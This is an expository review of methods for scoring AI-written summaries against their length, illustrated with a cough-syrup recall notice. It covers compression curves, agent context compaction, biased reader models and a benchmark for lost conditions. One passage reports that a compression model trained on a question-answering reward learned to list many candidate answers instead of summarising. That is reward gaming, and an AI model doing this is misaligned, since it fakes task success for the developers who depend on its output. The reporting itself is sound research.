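
One fact in the notice is worth 0.1 in accuracy, and 20 words are 0.1 of the notice's length, so at equal weights each additional correct fact offsets 20 additional words. Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Multiple System Summary Lengths*, call the score gained per additional word the marginal value of a longer summary. Summary B has three more correct facts than Summary A and 30 more words, or one fact per 10 words, so it scores higher. Summary C adds only one fact per 25 words, which is too few to offset its added length.

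But the number of extra words that one more right answer can offset depends on the length of the source and the number of questions, which have little to do with how much a reader is willing to read. With ten questions about a 2,000-word document, one more right answer would offset 200 extra words. The length term also has little effect on short summaries of long texts. Doubling the summary of an average-length Newsroom article from 27 to 54 words would lower the Ragas score by only 0.02 at equal weights, so the ranking of such summaries would depend almost entirely on accuracy.

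### Formulas from research

One way to make length count at high compression is to use the logarithm of the compression ratio, which falls by the same amount whenever a summary doubles in length. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting*, use this to score web pages that AI systems write about research papers:

score = accuracy × ln(compression ratio)

Ma and colleagues score web pages made from papers by multiplying each page's accuracy by the logarithm of its compression ratio. To measure accuracy, a model writes 100 questions about each paper, and six other models answer them from the text of the web page. Ma and colleagues chose the logarithm to reward brevity while dampening the effect of extreme compression, but brevity can still make up for very large losses of accuracy. A page with half the accuracy of another gets the same score if its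 compression ratio is the square of the other's. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pages had an accuracy of 0.807 at a ratio of 5.3× and scored 1.276, while Llama 3.1 70B's pages had an accuracy of 0.409 at 29.6× and scored 1.270. Of the 12 systems compared, Gemini produced the most accurate pages but had the second-lowest combined score.

On the recall notice, this formula gives Summary A 0.92, Summary B 0.97 and Summary C 0.62. The four-word summary "Tilbrook recalled cough syrup" scores 0.78, higher than Summary C, which has nine correct facts.

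Another approach is to choose a penalty that makes scores independent of length. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) counted the facts in a summary, giving more weight to those that also appear in other models' summaries of the same article, and measured Kendall's correlation between this weighted total and the summary's length.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted number of facts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
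| Divided by length | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Divided by the square root of length | 0.13 | −0.03 |

Raw counts favour long summaries, while dividing by length favours short ones. Wang, Lin and Kao chose to divide by the square root of length because its correlations are closest to zero, although on CNN/DailyMail they are hardly closer than those for plain division. For the recall notice, dividing the number of correct facts by the square root of the number of words gives 0.89 for Summary A, 0.99 for Summary B and 0.90 for Summary C.

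Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *QAPyramid*, penalise only summaries that are longer than a human-written reference. They break the reference into question-answer pairs, and people judge how many of these pairs a summary contains. They then multiply the score by:

penalty = e^((1 − summary length ÷ reference length) ÷ α)

Setting α to 6 reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.27 to −0.01. Together with a separate penalty for repetition, this moved GPT-4 from third to joint fifth among ten systems. Its summaries averaged 103 tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model processes), compared with 58 for the references. The length penalty is mild. If the reference for the recall notice had 50 words, a full copy of the notice would still score 0.61, compared with 0.40 for Summary A.

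A score that has zero correlation with length isn't neutral, because on average it gives longer summaries no credit for the additional facts they usually contain. A penalty based on the reference also assumes that the reference has the ideal length, which Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) call "a fairly strong assumption" in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*.

At the 2003 Document Understanding Conference, part of a series of summarisation evaluations, the organisers adjusted coverage for length by rewarding summaries shorter than the target and penalising the others. Radev, Otterbacher and colleagues (2003) report in *MEAD ReDUCs* that, on one task, their system had higher unadjusted coverage than a rival (0.25 compared with 0.22) but scored just below it after the adjustment.

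*Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) tested a length allowance for answers to questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?" An answer was allowed 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each correct fact it contained. Longer answers lost precision, and the final score treated recall as five times as important as precision. Voorhees called this weight arbitrary. With less emphasis on recall, a system whose answers averaged 165 characters rose from fourth place to first, while one that averaged 1,237 fell from sixth to last. The allowance also has to suit the text. The recall notice's ten facts would allow 1,000 characters, or about 200 words at five characters per word, so a full copy would not be penalized.

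Developers also use combined scores to train models. *ZipRL*, a method for compressing the text a model works with, uses a weighted sum of four terms, including compression ratio and information retention (*ZipRL*, 2026). Poor weights could do more harm in training than in evaluation, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores best, even if that is nearly empty text.

### Comparing summaries at a fixed length

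If all summaries have the same length, researchers can rank them by accuracy alone, without deciding how much accuracy to give up for brevity. According to Sun and colleagues, comparing summaries of equal length was normal practice in news summarisation from 2000 to 2015, but researchers largely abandoned it when neural models arrived.

They tested a program that picks sentences at random. When its average summary length rose from 43 to 85 words, its ROUGE score rose from 0.245 to 0.296, although its choice of sentences was no better. They therefore divide each system's score by the score of random summaries of the same length. One system's 82-word summaries had a ROUGE score of 0.409, while a compressed version with 43 words had 0.362. After the division, the compressed version scored higher, 1.47 to 1.38.

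Their method works less well for a coverage score. A random excerpt covers a fraction of the source's facts roughly equal to its fraction of the source's length, so dividing by that coverage amounts to counting facts per word, and Summary A would come first again.

Human ratings have the same bias. When Sun and colleagues raised the limit on excerpts from the start of news articles from 50 to 110 words, average ratings for informativeness rose from 4.13 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale. Ratings for verbosity, where a higher number means a less wordy text, fell only from 4.58 to 4.32. One remedy is to tell people how to treat length. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) asked judges to choose the summary that made better use of its length. Length then had no significant effect on their ratings.

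Cutting summaries to equal length is simple but can be unfair. In a test from *Jointly Extracting and Compressing Documents with Summary State Representations* (2019), people answered questions using summaries from several systems. The system with the longest summaries, averaging 76 words, came first when people saw the uncut summaries. After the researchers cut all summaries to the length of the human-written ones, a system that averaged 54 words came first. But a system might have put its most important facts earlier if it had known the limit. If Summary C mentioned the double dose in its last sentence, a cut at 50 words would remove the reason for the recall.

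Asking every system for the same length seems fairer. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) asked models for 100-word summaries and kept only articles whose human summaries had 95 to 105 words, which left 286 articles from CNN/DailyMail. A fixed percentage is more practical when sources vary in length. *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) provides three summaries of each long document, including one at 20% and one at 10% of its length.

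A comparison of systems at one fixed length may hold only for that length. In human rankings of systems from 2001, Shapira and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.61 between the rankings at 50 and at 400 words. The best system at 50 words was sixth at both 200 and 400. A fixed length therefore suits a developer with a fixed space to fill, such as a phone notification, better than one who wants to know which system is best in general. A curve of scores over many lengths would suit the second developer.

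### Setting a minimum, or reporting both numbers

When omissions are dangerous, it makes more sense to require a minimum accuracy and then choose the shortest summary that meets it. A minimum of 0.70 would select Summary B, and a minimum of 0.80 would select Summary C. If the summary must also name the batch and contain no errors, none of the three passes. This result is more useful than any score in the table, because an editor then knows to correct the number in Summary B before publishing it.

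*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns this rule into a statistical guarantee for extractive summaries. Suppose a hospital wants summaries to keep at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 90% of cases. A model scores every sentence for importance. For each of 100 documents whose important sentences are known, a program finds the highest score cut-off that still keeps at least 80% of those sentences. It then sorts the 100 cut-offs and uses the tenth lowest for new documents. Among methods that meet the requirement, the best is the one that removes the most sentences.

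The guarantee holds only if new documents resemble the 100 known ones and no language model rewrites the selected sentences. It covers the long-run success rate, not any particular summary.

Researchers can also compare whole systems by the length they need to reach a given score. *Evaluating Interactive Summarization* (2020) reports that, in one comparison based on word overlap, the weaker of two baselines needed about 40 more words, or 20%, to contain a similar amount of important content. People who don't have to choose a summary on the spot may find this easier to interpret than a difference of a few hundredths in a combined score.

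For published results, it is best to report accuracy and compression separately. "Accuracy 0.70 at 4× compression" lets readers decide how to weigh accuracy against length, while the combined score for the same summary, 0.725, could also describe one with an accuracy of 0.50 and a length fraction of 0.05. A single score is still convenient for sorting thousands of summaries automatically, as long as the weights and both component values are available.

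### Words, characters or tokens

Both parts of the pair need a unit of length, and the choice of unit can change close results. In the Ragas example, counting words instead of characters raised the score by 0.014, more than half of Summary B's lead over Summary C.

Measuring length in characters penalises long words, while measuring it in tokens penalises unusual names, codes and numbers, which models often split into several pieces. A summary full of batch numbers and dates can therefore look longer in tokens than in words. With Ma and colleagues' formula, the effect is greatest for long summaries. If a summary has 10% more tokens per word than its source, switching from words to tokens lowers the score by about 14% at 2× compression, but only 4% at 10×.

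Token counts also differ between models, so *Blind to the Human Touch* counts words separated by spaces instead. This works for English but not for Chinese, which is normally written without spaces between words. Counting characters is safer for Chinese if the source and the summary are in the same language.

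## How many facts survive as a summary gets shorter?

An accuracy score and a compression ratio describe a single summary. If a model summarises the same source at many lengths, the results form a curve that shows how many facts extra words add and at what length they stop adding more.

### Rate and distortion

Such curves come from information theory. When a program compresses a photograph by discarding detail, the rate is the amount of data it keeps, and the distortion is how much the result differs from the original. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate any method could achieve at a given distortion. For a summary, the rate can be its length in words, and the distortion can be the share of questions about the source that a reader model fails to answer correctly from the summary alone.

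| Text | Rate (words) | Distortion | Words per additional fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.0 | – |
| Summary A | 20 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Summary B | 50 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Summary C | 100 | 0.1 | 25 |
| The whole recall notice | 200 | 0.0 | 100 |

As summaries get longer, the distortion falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because each further fact takes more words than the last. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, prove that the best possible curve always has this shape. Using one summariser for half of the documents and another for the rest gives a result halfway between the two, so the best possible curve never lies above a straight line between two of its points. In their small example, where the sources are strings of four letters, the lowest average distortion is 0.75 with one-letter summaries, 0.25 with up to two letters and 0 with up to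 three. When they apply the theory to real texts, however, they measure distortion as the squared distance between embeddings, which doesn't measure how many facts are missing.

Nobody can calculate the true limit for a real document, so researchers plot what actual summarisers achieve. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) plots failed questions against word count. Its "operational" curve uses the best result at each length or below. The curve can't rise as length increases, because a writer with room for 500 words could still submit the 300-word version. The raw results, which can rise, are more useful for checking whether a model uses extra space well.

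### From main points to details

Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, measured such curves for current language models. They used passages from QuALITY, a collection of 300 long English texts that average about 5,000 tokens. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-5.2 divides a passage into segments of up to 200 words and outlines each one. The outline starts with a sentence for the main point and branches into sentences with more detail.
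2. A program merges these into one outline for the whole passage.
3. GPT-5.2 turns each sentence into multiple-choice questions and labels them with their level in the outline.
4. The model under test summarises the passage at increasing lengths.
5. GPT-4.1-mini answers the questions from each summary. The distortion is one minus its accuracy.

Unlike a single accuracy score, separate curves for each level show whether a summary keeps the main points before including details.

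Larger models generally had steeper curves, so they conveyed more with each additional word. But below about 300 words, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as larger models. Above about 500 words, the error rate of these two models hardly improved with length. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, these lengths correspond to compression ratios of roughly 12× and 7.5×. A small model may therefore be good enough for a short abstract but a poor choice for a two-page briefing. This conclusion is tentative because Gong and colleagues don't state how many passages the curves cover, and a small sample could hide differences between models at short lengths.

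Some curves rose, meaning the reader model could answer fewer questions from a longer summary. This happened with GPT-4.1-mini, which also had trouble writing summaries as long as requested. Gong and colleagues suggest that longer summaries may contain contradictions or invented facts that confuse the reader model. A simpler possible cause is that a model writes each summary from scratch, so the 600-word version may omit a fact that the 400-word version included. In a related experiment, Gong and colleagues gave the reader model material retrieved for each question instead of a summary. Error then fell steadily with length for every method, perhaps because adding another retrieved passage usually leaves the earlier ones in place.

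### The shortest text that keeps three facts

Gong and colleagues also define an ideal curve. They measure a fact's rate as the number of words in the assertion that states it. If a level of the outline has N assertions and a summary answers k of the N questions, its distortion is N − k. The lowest possible length for k correct answers is the total length of the k shortest assertions.

Suppose the recall notice had only five assertions, of 4, 6, 7, 9 and 14 words:

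| Assertion | Words | Total so far | Share of questions failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilbrook issued a recall. | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| The recall began on 3 March. | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Only bottles from batch L47 are faulty. | 7 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Buyers who want refunds must claim by 30 April. | 9 | 26 | 0.2 |
| The bottles contain twice the dose of medicine that is stated on the label. | 14 | 40 | 0.0 |

Keeping three facts takes at least 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 words, because any other three assertions are longer in total. A 25-word summary that kept three facts would be 8 words above the ideal.

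The ideal summary drops the double dose first because it is the longest assertion. All questions at one level of the outline count equally, so the method protects an important fact only if the outline puts it on a higher level. Gong and colleagues suggest combining the levels in a weighted sum with weights that depend on the task, so someone must still choose the weights, as with any single-number score.

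A more basic problem is that the ideal curve assumes each fact needs its own words. "Tilbrook recalled its only faulty batch, L47, on 3 March" states the first three facts in 10 words, well below the supposed minimum of 17. All five fit into 21 words instead of 40: "On 3 March, Tilbrook recalled its only faulty batch, L47, which has twice the labelled dose; claim refunds by 30 April." The curve shows how many words it takes to write a separate sentence for each fact, and a good writer can use fewer, so it is not a true lower limit. It also depends on how wordy the assertions are. If GPT-5.2 wrote longer ones, the supposed minimum would rise, although the source would be no harder to summarise.

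The 2025 paper on category theory, which shares three authors with the later one, partly solves this by splitting overlapping statements into parts that don't overlap. In one example, two statements both report that someone ate a roll, but one adds that the person was out walking and the other that the person was hungry. After the split, the eating counts once, and the walking and the hunger are separate additions. But the additions make no sense alone, so the number of words each one needs depends on what else the summary contains. If the summary already has a sentence about the recall, adding the date takes only three words, "on 3 March". Adding up fixed word counts therefore no longer gives the minimum length, and finding it would mean searching through possible wordings.

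### Measured curves

Research on shortening the texts that language models read provides more numbers. It usually aims to save money, since providers charge by the token, but it uses the same test, in which a reader model answers questions from the shortened text.

In *Cmprsr*, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) asked models to shorten meeting transcripts from the MeetingBank dataset to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 of their original length. Their own model, also called Cmprsr, is based on the small Qwen3-4B and trained to keep to the requested length. LLMLingua-2, an older program, shortens text only by deleting words it rates as unimportant. The table gives answer accuracy and, in brackets, the fraction of the original length that each method actually produced.

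| Method | Asked for 0.1 | Asked for 0.3 | Asked for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cmprsr | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.35 (0.32) | 0.43 (0.53) |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.17 (0.09) | 0.33 (0.27) | 0.41 (0.47) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.26 (0.29) | 0.29 (0.37) |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.17 (0.17) | 0.20 (0.24) | 0.22 (0.29) |

As expected, Cmprsr's accuracy rose more between length fractions of 0.10 and 0.32 (by 0.15) than between 0.32 and 0.53 (by 0.08). GPT-4.1-mini's curve looks almost flat at the end, partly because the model produced a text with a length fraction of 0.37 when asked for 0.5. Plotting accuracy against the requested length would therefore be misleading.

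The same problem affects a comparison at strong compression, where Zakazov and colleagues conclude that language models do well because they can rephrase. In a test of unmodified models asked to shorten texts to 0.1 of their original length, GPT-5-nano had the highest accuracy, but its texts were nearly three times as long as requested. The four models in the main results that stayed within 0.04 of the target had accuracies of 0.13 to 0.15, slightly below LLMLingua-2's 0.16. On these questions, much of the apparent advantage of rewriting came from extra length.

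The shape of the curve also depends on the text. On GSM8K, a set of short maths problems, Cmprsr's accuracy was 0.13, 0.46 and 0.72 at the three requested lengths, because a solver usually needs every number in the problem. On questions from LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, every method scored between 0.16 and 0.23 at every length. This suggests the scores depended mostly on something other than how much text was left.

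Zakazov and colleagues first used question answering as the reward when training their model. The model learned to list many possible answers instead of compressing the text well, so they switched to a reward based on summaries. A model trained on its question-answering score can therefore score well without producing a usable summary.

#### Main facts and fine details

A single curve for all facts can hide large differences between kinds of fact. In *Telegraph English*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a compact notation that puts each fact on its own line and replaces phrases with symbols. The notation reduced text segments of up to 1,000 words to an average of 58.5% of their original tokens. The researchers asked 4,081 questions about main facts and 801 about details such as exact figures and conditions. Both sets were multiple-choice, but the wrong options for the details were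 very close to the truth, such as 4.3% instead of 4.8%.

GPT-4o-mini was the only model tested on both sets. With Telegraph English, its accuracy fell by 3.4 points on main facts and 9.5 on details. With LLMLingua-2 at half length, it fell by 4.5 and 11.8 points. When LLMLingua-2 kept only a third of the text, the loss on details grew to 21 points. Arbuzov and colleagues report that losses on details are three to four times as high as on main facts, but for GPT-4o-mini the ratio is below three with both methods. Some of the difference between main facts and details may arise because the detail questions are harder. Telegraph English's small lead over LLMLingua-2 is uncertain because Telegraph English's texts were longer on average.

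Most of the errors they examined involved dates, units, conditions and relations between numbers. In one legal document, "30 calendar days" became "30D", and the reader model could no longer determine whether the deadline was in calendar or business days. A main point often appears several times in a source, while a detail like this may appear only once, so a single cut can remove it.

#### The reader matters too

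In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary summaries with a dense notation that mixes abbreviations, symbols and several languages and that people can hardly read. On QuALITY and MeetingBank, accuracy fell faster with ordinary summaries than with the dense notation as the texts got shorter. They report that the dense notation preserved 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length.

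That figure does not hold for every pair of models. On QuALITY, Claude answered 94.9% of the questions correctly from the full passages and 94.4% from passages that GPT-5.4 had compressed. Kimi answered 93.0% correctly from the full passages but 68.7% from its own compressed versions. The compressors may also have shortened the passages by different amounts. On another dataset, GPT-5.4 removed about 75% of the text and Gemini 3.1 Pro removed more than 95%.

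Kimi kept 74% of its original accuracy, but this overstates how much information survived, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the share kept to (68.7 − 25) ÷ (93.0 − 25), or 64%. Every curve of accuracy against summary length needs a point for an empty text, because accuracy without any text is rarely zero.

Accuracy doesn't always rise with length, even on average. In *PoC* (2026), accuracy rose steadily on most of the seven benchmarks as more text remained, but on one it peaked at about 43.5% of the full length, where it was higher than with the full text. In *UniCoRn* (2026), models answered broad overview questions better from compressed texts, scoring 0.35 with the full text and 0.75 with the best compression method, which replaced the text with a dense paraphrase. With the full text, models tended to write at length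 about a few subtopics and neglect the others. A shorter text can't contain more of the source's facts, but a model may make better use of the facts that remain.

### Questions that come later

AI agents work through a task in many steps and build up a long history of messages, documents and results. When this history gets too long, a program shortens it, often by having a model summarize it. Developers call this compaction. Any fact that compaction drops is missing from every later step.

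Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, tested how well a text shortened by a program serves questions asked only afterward. In the main experiment, they shortened 300 paragraphs from a reading-comprehension dataset to a quarter of their tokens. For comparison, they deleted sentences at random until the text had the same length.

When a model kept the sentences it selected as necessary for one known question, accuracy on that question was 11.4 points higher than with random deletion, while accuracy on the other questions was 0.4 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Summaries that two language models wrote for the known question showed a similar pattern. With these summaries, the reader model answered that question correctly in 88.5% and 89.2% of cases, about as often as with the full paragraph. On later questions,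 accuracy with one model's summaries was 2.9 points lower than with random deletion, and the other's showed no clear gain.

When the same models summarised without knowing the later questions, they did 7.6 and 10.9 points better than random deletion. LLMLingua-2 did slightly better still. It deletes words like "the" and "of" first, so it kept 48% of the meaningful words in the passages the later questions depended on, compared with 26% for random deletion of whole sentences.

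A summary of the recall notice written for a parent who asks whether a bottle is dangerous might therefore keep the batch and the dose but omit the refund deadline. A test that asks only about the danger won't detect the omission, however many questions it includes. *MMPact* (2026) separates the two kinds of question in its test of agents' histories, with 168 about the current task and 130 about possible follow-up tasks.

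LLMLingua-2 lost its advantage on recorded histories of a shop's customer-service agents, where the later questions required exact identifiers such as order numbers. When the histories were cut to a quarter of their tokens, choosing whole parts to suit the known question kept 66% of the identifiers needed later, compared with 52% for LLMLingua-2 and 42% for random deletion. The ranking of compression methods therefore depends on what kind of fact the reader will need.

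Milder compression does less damage. When Zhu and colleagues summarized conversation histories from LoCoMo, a benchmark for agents' memory, the average number of tokens per question fell from 2,820 to 1,366 and accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.1%. With the dense notation at about the same length, accuracy was 62.5%. However, scores depend heavily on the test's format. On a four-choice version of LoCoMo, Yao and colleagues found that a model with no memory answered 81.4% of the questions correctly.

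### Shortening and rewording

Compression is easily confused with abstractiveness, which is how far a summary's wording departs from that of its source. One sentence copied from a book is very highly compressed but not abstractive, while a paraphrase of the whole book could be as long as the original and share few phrases with it.

Two studies of older models found that more rewording went with more errors. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) sorted the training examples for a headline-writing task into four groups by how many of each headline's words came from the source. They trained a copy of BART on each group, and people judged the resulting headlines for 200 articles.

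| Training examples | Words taken from the source | Judgements of "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| Most reworded quarter | 50% | 72% |
| Second quarter | 61% | 80% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 87% |
| Least reworded quarter | 87% | 89% |

A new method can therefore appear to make summaries more accurate when it only makes the model copy more. Ladhak and colleagues found that most of the improvement from two published methods came from extra copying. But more rewording did not always make headlines less faithful. When they picked the most reworded headline that people judged faithful from the four versions, 98% were faithful, and only 64% of words came from the source. A program that tried to make this choice without human help reworded more than the ordinary model (65% of words from the source versus 76%) and was about as faithful (84% versus 83%).

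Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied how much models reworded their source text without retraining them. They penalised or rewarded copying long phrases as the summaries were generated, and collected human judgements of 10,200 summaries. For a model trained on CNN/DailyMail, raising the rewording score from 18% to 71%, on a scale from 0% (pure copying) to 100%, lowered the share of factual summaries from 91% to 77%.

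The training data had an even larger effect. At a rewording score of 50%, the trend lines give 84% factual summaries for the model trained on CNN/DailyMail and 57% for the one trained on XSum, so rewording explains only part of the difference between them. XSum's reference summaries often contain facts that are missing from the articles, so a model trained on them learns to add unsupported facts. Neither study deliberately varied summary length, so these results are limited evidence about the effect of compression.

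The trade-off may not hold for current models. In Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the human summaries were shorter than those of the five models, used a more varied vocabulary and followed the order of the source less closely. They still scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on four automatic measures of factual accuracy, which checked claims against outside knowledge. Evidently, a short, freely written summary isn't necessarily less accurate. But this compares people with models, and a varied vocabulary doesn't necessarily mean little copying. Testing whether the trade-off still exists would require repeating Dreyer and colleagues' experiment with a current model.

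### Fewer facts or more errors?

A wrong answer and a missing one raise the distortion equally, so a rate-distortion curve can't show whether short summaries are wrong or just incomplete. Summary A's six failures are all missing answers, but one of Summary B's three failures is a wrong answer.

Evidence suggests that false statements are more of a problem in long summaries than in short ones. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split the summaries into atomic facts and used an entailment check to score how well the source supported each one. Support usually declined towards the end of a summary, and the decline was worse in long summaries. In Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries of Wikipedia articles, the average score was between 0.73 and 0.77 in the first fifth and between 0.58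 and 0.69 in the last. Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline.

The entailment check may exaggerate the decline. It compares each fact with one source sentence at a time, so a closing statement that correctly combines several sentences can get a low score. The models are also from 2024 or earlier. Part of the decline was avoidable. When Llama summarised the source in pieces and then merged the results, the gap between the last fifth of the summary and the rest shrank from 10.3 points to 2.0.

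This agrees with the revision experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which adding missing facts to summaries of scientific papers made the summaries less consistent. A shorter summary mainly loses facts, and none of these studies shows that shortening a summary alone raises the share of false statements.

Still, shortening a sentence can make it false. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined 100 false statements in summaries by the stronger models it tested. In 83% of cases the model had misrepresented something in the source, and in 17% it had added an outside fact. Leaving out a few words can misrepresent a source. In Summary B, Tilbrook "has received no reports of injuries so far". An editor might shorten this to "nobody was injured", which saves five words but claims something Tilbrook doesn't know.

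## When does a summary pass although a fact was lost or changed?

If an editor shortened Summary B's sentence about injuries to "nobody was injured", a question about how many injuries had been reported would still get the answer "none", which matches the notice, so the altered summary would pass. A summary can wrongly pass because the question doesn't test the part that changed, as here, or because the reader model can answer correctly without the summary.

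### Right answers without the fact

A reader model may already know the answer, because many real documents concern companies, laws and events that also appear in its training data. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models answer correctly from texts that don't contain enough information. Gemini 1.5 Pro sorted questions from three datasets by whether the accompanying text supported a definite answer. It had scored 93% on this task in a test with 115 human-labelled examples. When the text was insufficient, leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases.

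*Toward Robust RALMs* (2024) uses a similar figure, the share of correct answers when the supplied documents lack the answer, to measure what a model remembers. Memory is probably the main cause of these correct answers, but Joren and colleagues also found others. Some questions had only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members, so the model could guess correctly. In other cases the model had to infer a missing connection. For example, one text described a Mickey's Safari video game and mentioned Mickey Mouse cartoons elsewhere, and the model had to infer that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

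Guessing alone can hide much of the difference between a poor summary and a good one. Summary A lacks six of the ten facts. If the questions are yes/no and the reader model guesses at random whenever the summary has no answer, it will answer three of the six questions about missing facts correctly on average. This raises Summary A's score from 0.40 to 0.70, which is what Summary B scores with a reader that never guesses.

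Clear instructions can prevent some of this. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects correctly with no text. Given three true but irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from the text, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. A summary is harder to ignore, however, because it is on the right topic. Joren and colleagues found that models declined less often when they had retrieved text, even though that text was often insufficient. The share of questions declined fell from 84.1% without text to 52% with it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A reader model that declines to answer without text may therefore still guess when it has an incomplete summary.

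The wording of the questions can also provide hints. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes/no questions about its own solution. The larger Claude Opus answered them, and Haiku then revised its solution. In 31% of the problems that Haiku corrected, every answer had been "yes". One question was whether the solution applied a tax only to the nonfood items, which strongly hints at the right method. Haiku wrote these questions itself, so the second attempt may have helped more than the hints did. On school maths problems that Opus could solve and Haiku at first could not, Haiku corrected 19.1% when it answered its own questions and 23.3% when Opus answered them.

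Rinberg and colleagues also point out that a predictable answer carries less than one bit of information. If 80% of the answers are "yes", each carries 0.72 bits on average, and if all of them are "yes", they carry none. Ragas and Mastra generate questions whose answers are all "yes", so all the information about the source is in the questions, which the reader model can see.

### Do reader models lean towards "yes"?

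A reader model that answers "yes" in uncertain cases would give Summary A a perfect score on such a test. Some evidence suggests that language models tend towards approval more generally. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The models correctly labelled over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

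Yes/no wording can itself change a model's answers. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared neutral choices, such as "valid" or "void", with yes/no versions of the same questions about legal texts. In English, all five models chose the second option more often when it was worded as "no". GPT-4o chose it 1,265 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version and 2,145 times in the yes/no version. When the question was whether the model disagreed, "no" stood for the first option, and all five models chose that option less often than in the neutral version. This result conflicts with Braun's conclusion that models lean towards "no" in English, whatever it means. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

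Later work suggests that the direction of yes-no bias depends on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten frontier models in 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas and found that bias in the form of the answers was widespread but different in each model. None of these studies had models answer questions from summaries, so a developer has to test the particular model used as the reader. A bias towards "yes" causes false passes, while a bias towards "no" makes complete summaries look incomplete.

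### Conditions and minority views

Even a perfect reader model can't detect the loss of a fact that no question covers. From Summary C, it would correctly answer "What is wrong with the syrup?" by saying that the syrup contains twice the dose on the label, but in the notice this is true only of batch L47. Without the question about the batch, the reader model would answer all nine remaining questions correctly from Summary C. Rinberg and colleagues describe a similar failure in their transcripts. Haiku asked about every step of a wrong solution to an algebra problem and Opus confirmed them all, but the mistake was in how Haiku had set up the problem, which none of the questions covered.

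Man, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *KEEP-BENCH*, built a test for losses of this sort. It has 4,102 cases, each with a question and a source text, and the source texts average about 3,100 tokens. For each case, they list the propositions that someone needs to answer the question properly. A model shortens the text, and GPT-5.2 then judges whether the short version states or clearly implies each proposition. The model passes a case only if every proposition survives. The cases are of three kinds:

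- **Parallel evidence.** A name in the question can refer to two things, and the short text must keep the evidence for both. In one case, a drama series and a documentary series are both called Midnight Spotlight and take place in different states. The question is about the county of a community called Lirion in the state where the series is set, and each state has a Lirion.
- **Conditional evidence.** A statement holds only under a condition, which must survive with it. For example, a region has 45,000 species of wildlife according to one survey from the last century, but other surveys give other numbers.
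- **Imbalanced evidence.** The text contains three or four valid answers, some with long supporting passages and others with a single sentence. In a case about returning online purchases, the rules of the European Union, China and Japan get most of the space and Australia's gets one sentence.

The table gives the share of cases in which everything was preserved. Gemma 4 31B did best among the openly available models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the other proprietary model.

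| Evidence | Cases | Gemma 4 31B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 900 | 57.6% | 63.8% | 31.9% |
| Conditional | 1,364 | 71.2% | 70.0% | 37.0% |
| Imbalanced, science | 1,010 | 69.9% | 45.5% | 60.3% |
| Imbalanced, policy | 828 | 65.8% | 65.0% | 22.6% |
| All cases | 4,102 | 66.8% | 61.6% | 38.7% |

The two best models shortened the texts by a factor of about 12 to 30, depending on the kind of case. Their instructions included the question, a warning about the particular difficulty and worked examples, which is more help than an ordinary summariser gets. Even so, Gemma lost the condition in about 15% of the conditional cases, and GPT-5.4-mini lost it in half. The ranking also changes with the kind of evidence, so a test with only one kind could be misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept everything twice as often as GPT-5.4-mini in the parallel cases but did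 worse than GPT-5.4-mini in the science cases.

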